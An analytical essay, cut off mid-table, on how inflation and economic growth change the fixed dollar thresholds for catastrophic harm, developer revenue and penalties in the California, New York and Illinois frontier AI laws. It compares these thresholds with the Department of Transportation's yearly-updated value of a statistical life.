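# How inflation and AI-driven growth change fixed dollar thresholds in AI law

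## How a fixed dollar threshold changes while a death count does not

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models, and the companies that develop it. Each law has to define catastrophe because the duties it places on developers concern catastrophic risk. All three set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

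The California text, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the numbers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such harm in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. These numbers are harm thresholds, meaning the number of casualties or amount of damage at which a law treats an event as catastrophic.

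An incident of a listed kind qualifies if it meets either threshold. One that kills 60 people qualifies even if it damages no property, and so does one that destroys $1.2 billion of property and hurts nobody. An incident with 40 casualties and $900 million of damage does not qualify, because the rule does not add the two kinds of harm together.

A threshold of fifty deaths will still require fifty deaths in 2046, but a billion dollars will almost certainly buy less than it does now and, in a growing economy, will be a smaller share of total output. As that happens, a smaller real loss will meet the dollar threshold, even if legislators never change the text.

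### The implied exchange rate

A law that treats two quantities of harm as equally catastrophic also sets a ratio between them. Write D for the dollar threshold and N for the casualty threshold. The implied exchange rate is then

R = D / N

and for the rule in the three states it is $1 billion / 50, or $20 million per casualty.

R follows from the text by arithmetic, and legislators need not have intended it or even calculated it. They may have picked each number separately, as a round figure that sounded grave enough, and nothing in the rule commits a state to spend $20 million to spare one person from injury. R reflects where the legislature set the two thresholds for the same category. If the property damage threshold moves and the casualty threshold doesn't, the law puts a different amount of property damage in the same category as fifty casualties.

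An amendment to the California bill doubled the ratio R. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, which gives an R of $10 million. A later Assembly analysis lists 50 people and the same $1 billion, which gives $20 million. The amendment made it easier for a deadly incident to qualify, which may have been its purpose, but it also changed R, whether or not anyone was considering the dollar value of a life.

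The rule counts deaths and serious injuries together in N, so R is a sum per casualty, not per death. Suppose an incident causes 10 deaths and 40 serious injuries, and a serious injury is a quarter as bad as a death. The total harm is then equivalent to 20 deaths, and $1 billion divided by 20 is $50 million. With 50 deaths and no injuries, the figure is $20 million. This matters for any comparison with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which counts only deaths. The VSL is the sum an agency places on many small reductions in risk that together should prevent one death.

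Counting deaths and serious injuries together makes the threshold more stable over time. As emergency medicine improves, some people who would have died survive with serious injuries instead. If the law counted only deaths, the same attack would slowly become less likely to qualify, but under the combined count these survivors are still included. The casualty threshold does change a little, because 50 people become a smaller fraction of a growing population, but it changes slowly compared with the dollar threshold.

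### Two measures of the change

A threshold's nominal amount is the dollar figure written in the law. Its real value is what that sum can buy after adjusting for inflation. Converting one to the other requires a price index, which in the United States is usually the consumer price index (CPI) compiled by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the CPI as the average change in what consumers pay for a representative basket of goods and services. The bureau records about 80,000 prices a month and, for most series, sets the average level of 1982 to 1984 at 100. An index of 110 then means that prices have risen 10 percent since that period.

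If P_0 is the index in the year of enactment and P_t the index t years later, then

real value = D / (P_t / P_0)

The other yardstick is nominal GDP, the value of a country's yearly output at current prices. It rises with inflation and also with real growth, meaning growth in the quantity of goods and services. Dividing the threshold by it gives

share of the economy = D / GDP_t

Nominal and real growth can differ widely. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that produces the GDP figures, reported nominal growth at an annual rate of 8.3 percent and real growth of 4.4 percent. A full year at those rates would reduce a fixed threshold's share of the economy by almost 8 percent, and real growth would account for somewhat more than half of that decline. But a single quarter is a poor guide. Real growth fell to 0.5 percent in the next quarter, according to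 the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). The threshold's share drifts over decades, which is easier to show with round numbers.

If inflation is 3 percent a year, prices rise by a factor of 1.03^10, or about 1.344, over ten years, and $1 billion then buys what $744 million buys today. After twenty years, it buys what $554 million buys today. With real growth of 2 percent a year as well, nominal GDP rises by about 5.06 percent annually. The table gives the figures for this case.

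| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dollar threshold, nominal | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Dollar threshold, real value in today's money | $1 billion | $744 million | $554 million |
| Implied exchange rate in today's money | $20 million | $14.9 million | $11.1 million |
| Share of the economy, compared with today's share | 100% | 61% | 37% |
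| Nominal sum that would keep pace with prices | $1 billion | $1.34 billion | $1.81 billion |
| Nominal sum that would keep pace with GDP | $1 billion | $1.64 billion | $2.68 billion |

The threshold's real value indicates roughly how much physical destruction it takes to reach it, while its share of the economy measures how large that loss is for the country that suffers it. The two can move in opposite directions. If prices fell while output grew quickly, the real value of $1 billion would rise, but its share of the economy could still fall.

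A legislature can prevent some of this by indexing, which means adjusting a legal amount automatically by a published statistic. With the CPI, the formula is D_t = D × (P_t / P_0). Indexing is old and common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists Social Security payments and the federal income tax structure among the CPI's uses, and its *How to Use the Consumer Price Index for Escalation* identifies private-sector wage agreements as the most common contracts that use the index. "CPI" alone is ambiguous because the agency publishes thousands of series. It advises drafters to name the population, area, items and base period, and to use figures that are not seasonally adjusted.

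Indexing a threshold to the CPI keeps its real value constant, but its share of the economy still falls as real output grows. In the example above, an indexed threshold would be $1.81 billion after twenty years, and its share of the economy would be about a third smaller than at the start.

The CPI may also be the wrong index for damage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that the best measure of inflation depends on the use, and recommends the CPI mainly for adjusting payments to consumers. The CPI basket includes food, rent, clothing and medical care, but excludes investment items such as stocks and real estate. A cyberattack on a power grid could destroy transformers, which households do not buy. If the cost of replacing industrial equipment rose faster than consumer prices, the amount of destroyed equipment needed to reach a CPI-indexed threshold would still shrink over time.

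### Which way drift pushes a law

Drift here means that a law's effect changes because circumstances change while its text stays the same. The direction of the drift depends on how the law uses the dollar amount.

Inflation pushes more events over a fixed dollar threshold for harm. An attack that would destroy $800 million of property at today's prices falls short of a $1 billion threshold. If replacement costs rise by 3 percent a year, the same attack on the same buildings and machines would cost about $984 million in seven years and $1.01 billion in eight, when it would count as a catastrophe. Because the California and New York definitions concern foreseeable risk, even without an attack, a developer that assesses its models for catastrophic risk would have to include scenarios that it could once leave out.

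The casualty limb stays fixed, so the additional events all qualify through property damage alone. The exchange rate in the table falls from $20 million to $11.1 million per casualty, which lowers the dollar value the ratio places on life, but in practice nobody loses protection. An incident with 51 casualties qualifies in year twenty just as it does today. It shares the category with a growing number of incidents in which no one was hurt, because the property damage that counts as a catastrophe becomes milder while the casualty requirement stays the same.

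A coverage threshold is the level of revenue, spending or computing power at which a law begins to apply to a developer or model. When it is set in dollars, its real value also falls over time. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. A developer that takes in $400 million today and raises its prices with 3 percent inflation crosses that line in the eighth year, even if it gains no customers. One whose revenue grows with nominal GDP, at 5.06 percent, crosses it in the fifth. The California legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a revenue threshold that falls in real terms works against that aim. The effect is limited because the developer must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Inflation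 does not change that threshold, although the cost of reaching it can change.

Penalty caps, by contrast, weaken with inflation. In California the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At 3 percent inflation, a $1 million cap is worth $744,000 in today's money after ten years and $554,000 after twenty. What a developer saves by not complying, such as the salaries of the people who would have written the safety plan, tends to rise with prices. If the chance of detection stays the same, the expected penalty therefore shrinks relative to the expected saving and deters less. How much this matters depends on the company. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's sales even before inflation, and bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

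If all the dollar amounts in a statute stay fixed, it can come to cover more companies and more kinds of incident while punishing each violation less.

### Policy drift in political science

The word "drift" has a longer history in the study of the welfare state. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) used it for "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that occur without significant changes in their structure. Hacker argued that the rules of American social programmes had stayed much the same while the risks that families faced had changed, so the same rules covered less. Hacker was disagreeing with scholars who had found few cuts and concluded that the programmes were intact.

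Hacker wrote that drift may be inadvertent or may come from deliberate efforts to block an update. The main example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on workplace benefits. Under a little-noticed clause, states could not regulate health plans that employers financed directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans. To keep the exemption, they then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause. Meanwhile, the pooling of medical risk across firms kept declining.

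Hacker distinguished drift from three other kinds of policy change. Formal revision replaces or amends a policy, conversion turns it to new purposes through the discretion of those who run it, and layering puts a new policy on top of the old one. Drift is most likely where a policy leaves little room for discretion and the political system makes legislation hard. A dollar figure in a statute leaves almost no room for discretion, because officials can't reinterpret $1,000,000,000 over time as they can read "serious injury" more broadly or narrowly.

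In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) first illustrate drift with the eroding value of standards that aren't indexed to inflation, such as the minimum wage. They describe indexing as one way policymakers try to avoid the difficulty of passing updates. They also distinguish drift that contracts a policy, as in labor law, from drift that expands it, as in federal disability insurance. In these terms, a harm threshold or a revenue threshold drifts toward expansion, and a penalty cap drifts toward contraction.

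None of this shows that a dollar amount should be updated. Hacker warned against assuming that social policy should naturally adjust to every change in risk. The same caution applies here, because a legislature might be content for its AI law to reach smaller developers over time.

The theory suggests where pressure for an update will come from. Galvin and Hacker observe that blocking a change is generally far easier than making one, and that those who gain from drift have good reason to block changes. AI developers lose from drift when a falling threshold brings them under a law or adds to the incidents they must plan for, but they gain when a penalty cap erodes. The industry will therefore probably ask for higher thresholds and leave the caps alone. The public loses when the caps erode, but it is unlikely to notice a loss of 3 percent a year.

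## California, New York and Illinois: an indexed threshold replaced by a fixed one

In 2024 the California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have adjusted its dollar thresholds for inflation. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

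The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined critical harm to include at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would have adjusted that amount for inflation every year. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted set the threshold at $1 billion and do not adjust it for inflation.

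### How SB 1047 would have adjusted its thresholds

The adjustments would have started on January 1, 2026. They relied on the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, the state's counterpart to the national CPI, which California's Department of Industrial Relations publishes. The method was to take the change in the annual index over the calendar year that had just ended, apply it to the current threshold, and round to the nearest $100. If the index had risen from 340.0 to 350.5, for example, the threshold would have become

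$500,000,000 × (350.5 / 340.0) = $515,441,176

or $515,441,200 after rounding. A year later the calculation would have started from that figure.

By December 2026 the clause would have raised the $500 million threshold once, by California's 2025 inflation rate. The threshold would then be $510 million at 2 percent inflation, $515 million at 3 percent and $520 million at 4 percent. A second adjustment in January 2027 would bring it to about $530 million if inflation were 3 percent in both years.

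The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises drafters to specify exactly which index they mean. The clause specified the area and the population but not the items, although "all items" is the natural reading. It also left some doubt about whether the "annual" index meant the average for the year or the figure for December. The index had to cover the year up to December 31, but nobody could have published that number by January 1, so developers would have begun each year without knowing the new threshold. Because the clause referred to the change in the index rather than to an increase, a year of falling prices would have lowered the threshold.

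These gaps would have done little harm. They could have left a few weeks of doubt about whether the threshold was $510 million or $515 million, but estimates of the damage from a cyberattack on a power grid might differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. For the same reason, rounding to the nearest $100 was more precise than necessary. Rounding to the nearest million would have worked as well and produced a number people could remember.

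SB 1047 applied the same adjustment to its coverage thresholds, where it fitted less well because the price of computing can fall while consumer prices rise. Until 2027, the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A second test, for models made by further training an existing one, used a $10 million threshold. If a training run costs $130 million and cloud prices drop by 10 percent a year, the same run costs $105.3 million two years later. A fixed $100 million threshold would still cover it, but a threshold that rose by 3 percent a year would have reached $106.1 million and would exclude it. Indexing would then have excluded models that were as capable as those the bill covered before.

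There was also a drafting gap, because the $10 million figure appeared again in the definition of a "covered model derivative" without an adjustment clause. The two amounts started equal but would have diverged from the first January onward.

The bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts using an index. For the computing threshold, it told California's Government Operations Agency to set a new figure by regulation every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

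SB 1047 does not imply an exact exchange rate between dollars and casualties, because it referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. If a court had read that as 25 people, the rate would have been $20 million per casualty, and at 100 people it would have been $5 million. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill set no dollar threshold and referred only to mass casualties. Its list ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity", which left room for judgment but meant developers could not have known precisely where the line lay.

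### The change from 100 people to 50

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It is a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model. It includes a casualty number, which SB 1047 lacked, but no inflation adjustment.

The amendment that doubled the implied exchange rate also cut that number from 100 to 50 in July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill with the old number and includes the amendments Wiener had agreed to, which have the new number.

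The committee explained its amendments on transparency, scope, incident reporting, audits and penalties one by one, but gave no reason for halving the casualty threshold. That change appears only in the marked-up text, among the remaining changes introduced as "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The committee's summary also described the threshold as 100 deaths, although the bill counted serious injuries as well.

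New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced that January, replaced the earlier text with one modeled on California's, including the threshold of 50 people. The amendment became law in March 2026. It also borrowed from California's findings, listing "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI.

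Illinois came third, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as enrolled, has the same two numbers and no clause to adjust either. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the sponsor filed the first of four Senate floor amendments on May 11, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. This schedule left little time to debate where the numbers came from.

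The rate of $20 million per casualty is now in three statutes because two legislatures copied the result of one unexplained amendment in California. This weakens any claim that the rate reflects what society thinks a life is worth, as a federal agency's value of a statistical life is meant to.

The table sets the versions side by side.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
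|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Dollar threshold for harm | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Implied exchange rate | No exact figure | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Dollar threshold for coverage | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
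| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Inflation adjustment | Yearly, by California CPI | None | None | None | None |
| Who can change the coverage threshold | Formula for dollars, agency for computing power | Attorney general | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

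### What counts toward the billion

California's drafters also changed which losses count toward the threshold that summer. The July bill covered damage to "rights in money or property" from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct. The enacted law covers damage to, or loss of, property from a single incident. If a model stole $2 million from each of a thousand companies over several months, the $2 billion total could have counted as one scheme under the July wording. Under the final wording, a developer can argue that there were a thousand incidents, each far below the threshold. If that argument succeeds, the change in wording raised the effective threshold for such harms by more than decades of inflation will lower it.

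All three states also exclude losses in the value of equity (company shares), which would otherwise count because the laws define property as "tangible or intangible". Without this exclusion, the dollar threshold would be very easy to reach. If a cyberattack caused the shares of a company worth $1 trillion to fall by 0.1 percent, shareholders would lose $1 billion, though the shares might regain that value within the week.

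Excluding share losses also slows the threshold's decline relative to the losses that count toward it. The stock market's value depends on profits and on what investors will pay for them, and over long periods it has grown faster than consumer prices. If share losses counted, a fixed $1 billion would shrink faster relative to them than it does relative to buildings and machines.

Other intangible property still counts, at least on the face of the text. Money stolen from bank accounts presumably qualifies, and stolen trade secrets might too. The income a hospital loses while its computers are down is a harder case, since the hospital has lost earnings but arguably no property. These categories matter for the choice of index because no single index would keep the threshold constant for both physical damage and bank theft. The cost of rebuilding a substation follows the price of equipment and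 labor, while the amount a thief can take from a bank grows with its deposits, which tend to grow with the economy.

### Why the adjustment disappeared

The official explanations of SB 53 give no reason for dropping the inflation adjustment. The July analysis compares SB 53 with SB 1047 on the shutdown requirement, the audits, the proposed board and the penalties, but doesn't mention the adjustment. A second analysis, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on September 11, lists how Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. That list also omits the adjustment, which is unsurprising because the July version of the bill already lacked it. The parts of Newsom's veto message that the committee reproduced don't mention it either. Newsom wrote that "adaptability is critical" and objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size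 and cost instead of their uses.

One possible reason for dropping the adjustment is that the higher figure made it seem unnecessary. At 3 percent inflation, an indexed threshold that started at $500 million would take between 23 and 24 years to reach $1 billion. Until then, a fixed $1 billion threshold would be more lenient for developers. A legislator who expected to rewrite the law long before the late 2040s would have had little reason to care whether the threshold was indexed.

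The drafters may also have dropped indexing because less depended on the threshold. Under SB 1047, the harm threshold helped determine whether a developer could lawfully release a model. Under SB 53, it mainly determines which risks the developer must assess and describe, and which incidents it must report, so an error of a few percent matters less. Or the drafters may have started from a new text and not thought to carry over the indexing clause. The available record is consistent with all of these explanations.

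The lack of indexing has had little effect so far. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, about fourteen months ago. If prices have risen at 3 percent a year since then, $1 billion now buys what $966 million bought when the law was signed. The figure is $977 million at 2 percent and $955 million at 4 percent. No developer can forecast the damage from a hypothetical attack precisely enough for this difference to change its conclusions.

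Illinois doesn't require developers to publish frameworks until January 1, 2028, two and a half years after the $1 billion figure appeared in California's July 2025 draft. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion will by then be worth $929 million in July 2025 dollars. Each state that copies the figure adds another threshold that will have lost some of its value before the law's duties begin.

### Who can propose a new number

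SB 1047 would have changed its thresholds by formula and by regulation. SB 53 moved away from both in stages.

The July version still let the attorney general adopt regulations each year to update the definition of a "large developer", the kind of company that the bill covered. This followed the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto, which recommended mechanisms for updating the values of thresholds and, where necessary, replacing the metrics themselves. However, bringing in developers that were less well resourced, or well behind the frontier, would have taken a new law. The attorney general could therefore have raised the revenue test to keep pace with inflation, but could not have lowered it to cover smaller companies.

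By September that power had been removed from the bill, one of the changes the committee says were made to address opposition. Instead, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments every year and send recommendations to the legislature. Industry groups had pressed for a narrower bill and got one, but the change also removed a way to raise the revenue threshold without a vote, an option some of their members may later want.

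The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. The enacted text in AGORA limits its recommendations to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether the definition of "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced" companies. It does not have to consider inflation, but if it wanted to raise the $500 million threshold, it could easily argue that a company with that revenue was no longer well resourced. It must also consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law applies and whether outsiders can check this, and a published formula would do well on both criteria.

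The three definitions do not include "catastrophic risk," and the department's yearly review does not cover the penalty cap either. The attorney general's earlier power had the same gap, since it covered only the definition of a developer. From the July draft of SB 53 onward, then, no one outside the legislature was responsible for reconsidering the $1 billion figure. The department could presumably raise the subject anyway, and so could legislators, but the yearly review does not require it.

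An amendment would also have to change the number in two places, because the enacted law defines catastrophic risk in both the Business and Professions Code and the Labor Code, with slightly different wording. In the July draft, the whistleblower section cross-referenced the definition in the main part of the bill. If the legislature updated only one of the enacted definitions, employees and their employers would use different thresholds.

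New York and Illinois require broader reviews. Starting January 1, 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders and include "recommended updates to this article, if any". Illinois gives the same task to its emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, beginning by January 1, 2029. Either body could recommend a new harm threshold, an indexing clause or a higher penalty. Illinois seems to have considered a narrower review first. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a February bill by the same sponsor, would have had a different department review "definitions and standards".

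California's department must answer a short list of questions every year, while the officials in New York and Illinois may recommend anything or nothing. Their broader review isn't necessarily better, because after a year with a serious incident they will have more urgent matters to write about than the price level. The dollar amounts would be more likely to get attention if the legislature required each report to include a line giving their current real value, which would take almost no work.

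None of these bodies can change the number. New York's office can adopt rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, but a rule replacing $1 billion with another figure would contradict the statute. California's department must align its recommendations with federal definitions where they suit the purposes of the state's law. That requirement would matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would let an agency raise some thresholds but not the one for harm.

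### Is $500 million in revenue still a lot?

SB 53 originally covered developers based on computing power alone. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, the figure the AI company Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, again in response to opposition. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million would take 54 years to fall to the value $100 million had at the start.

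The revenue threshold determines which duties apply to a developer that trains a frontier model. Developers below it must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Those above it must also write and follow a risk framework and summarize their assessments, and in Illinois they must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. In all three states, the civil penalties for breaking the main duties apply only to large developers, so the threshold also determines whom the attorney general can fine.

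In May 2026, the month Illinois legislators passed SB 315, Jeremy Kudon made the industry's case that $500 million in revenue is becoming a small sum. If he is right, a rule meant for very large companies will soon apply to mid-sized ones.

Kudon's argument makes no difference for the leading developers, whose revenues are many times $500 million. The enacted laws also count affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside a large technology company meets the threshold through its parent's sales. The argument concerns younger companies that have raised enough money to train a frontier model and are now finding customers.

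For fast-growing developers, growth matters far more than inflation. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue that doubles its sales every year passes a fixed $500 million threshold after 3.32 years. If the threshold rose by 3 percent a year, the developer would pass it after 3.47 years, less than two months later. A company whose sales rose only with inflation of 3 percent a year would take 78 years to grow from $50 million to $500 million.

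So Kudon may be right that $500 million is becoming a small sum for an AI company, but an inflation adjustment does almost nothing about it. AI companies are growing faster, and the CPI does not measure that. A threshold tied to the revenue of the largest developers, or a rule covering a fixed number of the largest companies, would address the complaint more directly. Either would also be harder to apply, because a developer would need its competitors' figures to know whether the law applied to it.

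Eight months earlier, in the September analysis, other industry groups had made nearly the opposite objection. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that the revenue test left out small developers whose models could be just as dangerous, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. On that view, drift corrects a mistake, because the threshold excludes somewhat fewer companies each year.

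The legislature's findings support both sides. In them, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies, but also warns that these companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This suggests the legislature expected to decide deliberately when to extend the law. Inflation and growth will extend it automatically, although only to companies that also pass the threshold of 10^26 operations.

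### Penalties that once followed the cost of the model

The penalties changed more than any other number. Under SB 1047, as the committee described it, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. The maximum for a first offense would have been about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, which cost just over $100 million to train, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

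A penalty of this kind does not need to be indexed to inflation, because the maximum rises with what developers spend on training, whether the cause is inflation or larger models. But the maximum also falls when computing becomes cheaper, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

SB 53 replaced the percentages with dollar amounts. The July amendments had several penalty tiers, from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that did. The enacted law has a single maximum of $1 million per violation, which the committee called "much more lenient" than the earlier bill. New York made a similar cut when it amended the RAISE Act after passage, lowering the maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

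Illinois adopted New York's figures. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the version the Senate sent to the House, contains the two caps and the exclusion for lost equity. LegiScan lists no House amendments, so these provisions should have become law unchanged.

California and New York cut their maximum penalties by nine tenths within months. Inflation of 3 percent would take 78 years to reduce a penalty's value by as much. If the caps are too low, the main reason is therefore the amounts the legislatures chose, though inflation slowly makes the problem worse. The industry coalition argued that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. That is a fair point for an isolated late filing, although $1 million is only the maximum and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

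New York and Illinois do have one amount that keeps pace with costs. Both states divide the cost of running the law among large developers, so if salaries at the agency rise, the charge rises too, without an index or a new vote. But the fine for failing to file the accompanying disclosure statement is $1,000 a day in both states until a legislature changes it.

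## The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life: an amount updated every year

The exchange rate in the three state laws will stay at $20 million per casualty until a legislature changes it. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), which also relates money to lives, has risen every year since 2012, from $9.1 million for that year to $14.2 million for 2025. The department's analysts use the VSL to judge whether a safety measure, such as a stronger guardrail or a rule on truck brakes, is worth its cost.

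### What the VSL measures

Suppose 100,000 drivers use a road, and an improvement would cut each driver's yearly risk of dying there by 1 in 100,000. Each driver would pay $142 a year for it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die each year, though nobody could know which one. The VSL is the sum the group would pay to prevent one expected death. It also equals one driver's payment divided by the change in that driver's risk:

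VSL = $142 / (1/100,000) = $14.2 million

The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) says that the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) has often misled the public and decision-makers, because the figure values reductions in risk and not life as such. The department also assumes that the amount people will pay rises in proportion to the risk removed, so someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to remove a risk of 5 in 10,000. This can't hold for large risks, because removing a risk of 1 in 100 at the same rate would cost $100,000 a year, more than most people earn. The department accepts that a constant VSL does not suit risks of that size.

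In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the income the victim would have earned. Economists came to think this was far too low, since people don't value their family and friends mainly for their earning capacity. Most estimates now come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $900 more a year, workers who take it accept $900 for that risk, which gives a VSL of $9 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the extra pay for danger from the pay for skill or bad hours, and they have to assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are.

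*Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) explains where the department's starting figure came from. A panel of five economists advised the department to rely only on recent wage studies that used a federal census of deaths at work. The department found 15 such studies, excluded six and averaged the other nine. Their estimates ranged from $7.17 million to $12.84 million, with an average of $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. Two of the excluded studies had estimates of $21.65 million and $36.17 million, which the department considered implausibly high.

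### The update formula

The department updates the VSL for prices and for real income:

VSL_t = VSL_0 × (P_t / P_0) × (I_t / I_0)^ε

P is the national consumer price index for all urban consumers. I is the median weekly earnings of wage and salary workers in constant dollars, a series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by one percent, and the department has set it at 1.0 since 2013.

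For the update it published in 2016, the Department of Transportation reported that prices had risen by 3.23 percent between 2012 and 2015 and real median earnings by 1.79 percent. The calculation is

$9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179^1.0 = $9.60 million

which matches the $9.6 million it adopted. The calculation spans three years because it starts from the 2012 baseline and not from the previous year's figure.

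With an elasticity of 1.0, the formula in effect ties the VSL to the median worker's nominal pay. Real earnings are nominal earnings divided by the price index, so when the formula multiplies them by the same index, prices cancel out. From 2012 to 2015, both nominal median pay and the VSL before rounding grew by about 5.1 percent.

This protects the VSL from inflation only as long as wages keep up with prices. The VSL also shifts when the mix of people with jobs changes. In 2020 it rose from $10.9 million to $11.6 million, or 6.4 percent, although consumer prices rose by little more than 1 percent. The pandemic had put many low-paid people out of work, which raises the median wage among those still employed even if nobody gets a raise. That probably explains most of the jump. The next year, the VSL rose only 1.7 percent.

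The department chose the median because it wanted a figure for the typical traveler, and very high incomes raise the average but not the median. It excludes income from sources other than work for a similar reason. If economic growth mainly raised profits and top salaries, GDP would therefore rise much faster than the VSL.

### Why the income elasticity went from 0.55 to 1.0

Before 2013 the department used an elasticity of 0.55, so a 10 percent rise in real income raised the VSL by a little over 5 percent. It took 0.55 as the midpoint of the 0.5 to 0.6 range in a 2003 review by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy.

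Newer research produced much higher estimates. Trottenberg and Rivkin cite a 2010 study by Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak that found an overall elasticity of 1.44, and a 2004 study by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn with estimates between 1.5 and 1.6. Theoretical work also suggested a figure above 1.0. The department nevertheless went no higher than 1.0 because the findings seemed unsettled. It also doubted whether comparing rich and poor workers at one time shows how a whole population's attitude to risk changes as it grows richer. A worker who earns twice as much as a neighbor may demand much more money to accept danger, but that doesn't show what both would demand if everyone's pay doubled.

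The choice of elasticity makes little difference over a few years. With the old elasticity, the 2015 figure would have been $9.5 million instead of $9.6 million. The gap becomes large over decades. The table starts from today's $14.2 million and assumes that real median wages grow by 1.07 percent a year, the long-run forecast the department used in 2013.

| Income elasticity | Where the figure comes from | VSL after 30 years, in 2025 dollars |
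|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Department's choice before 2013 | $16.9 million |
| 1.0 | Department's choice since 2013 | $19.5 million |
| 1.44 | Overall estimate by Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak | $22.5 million |

The choice of income measure matters as much as the elasticity. In 2011 the department based its projections on labor productivity, which it expected to grow by 1.6 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.55, the real VSL would grow by 0.88 percent a year. In 2013 the department raised the elasticity to 1.0 but switched to median wages, so projected VSL growth rose only to 1.07 percent. If it had kept using productivity, the figure would have been 1.6 percent. Anyone who proposes tying a legal threshold to income faces the same choice, and productivity and median wages can grow at different rates for a long time.

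### Fifty lives and a billion dollars

The table gives the full VSL series from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. It compares each year's VSL with a fixed $20 million. The last column divides $1 billion by the VSL to show how many prevented deaths the department would value at $1 billion.

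| Year | VSL | $20 million divided by the VSL | Deaths equivalent to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $9.1 million | 2.20 | 110 |
| 2013 | $9.2 million | 2.17 | 109 |
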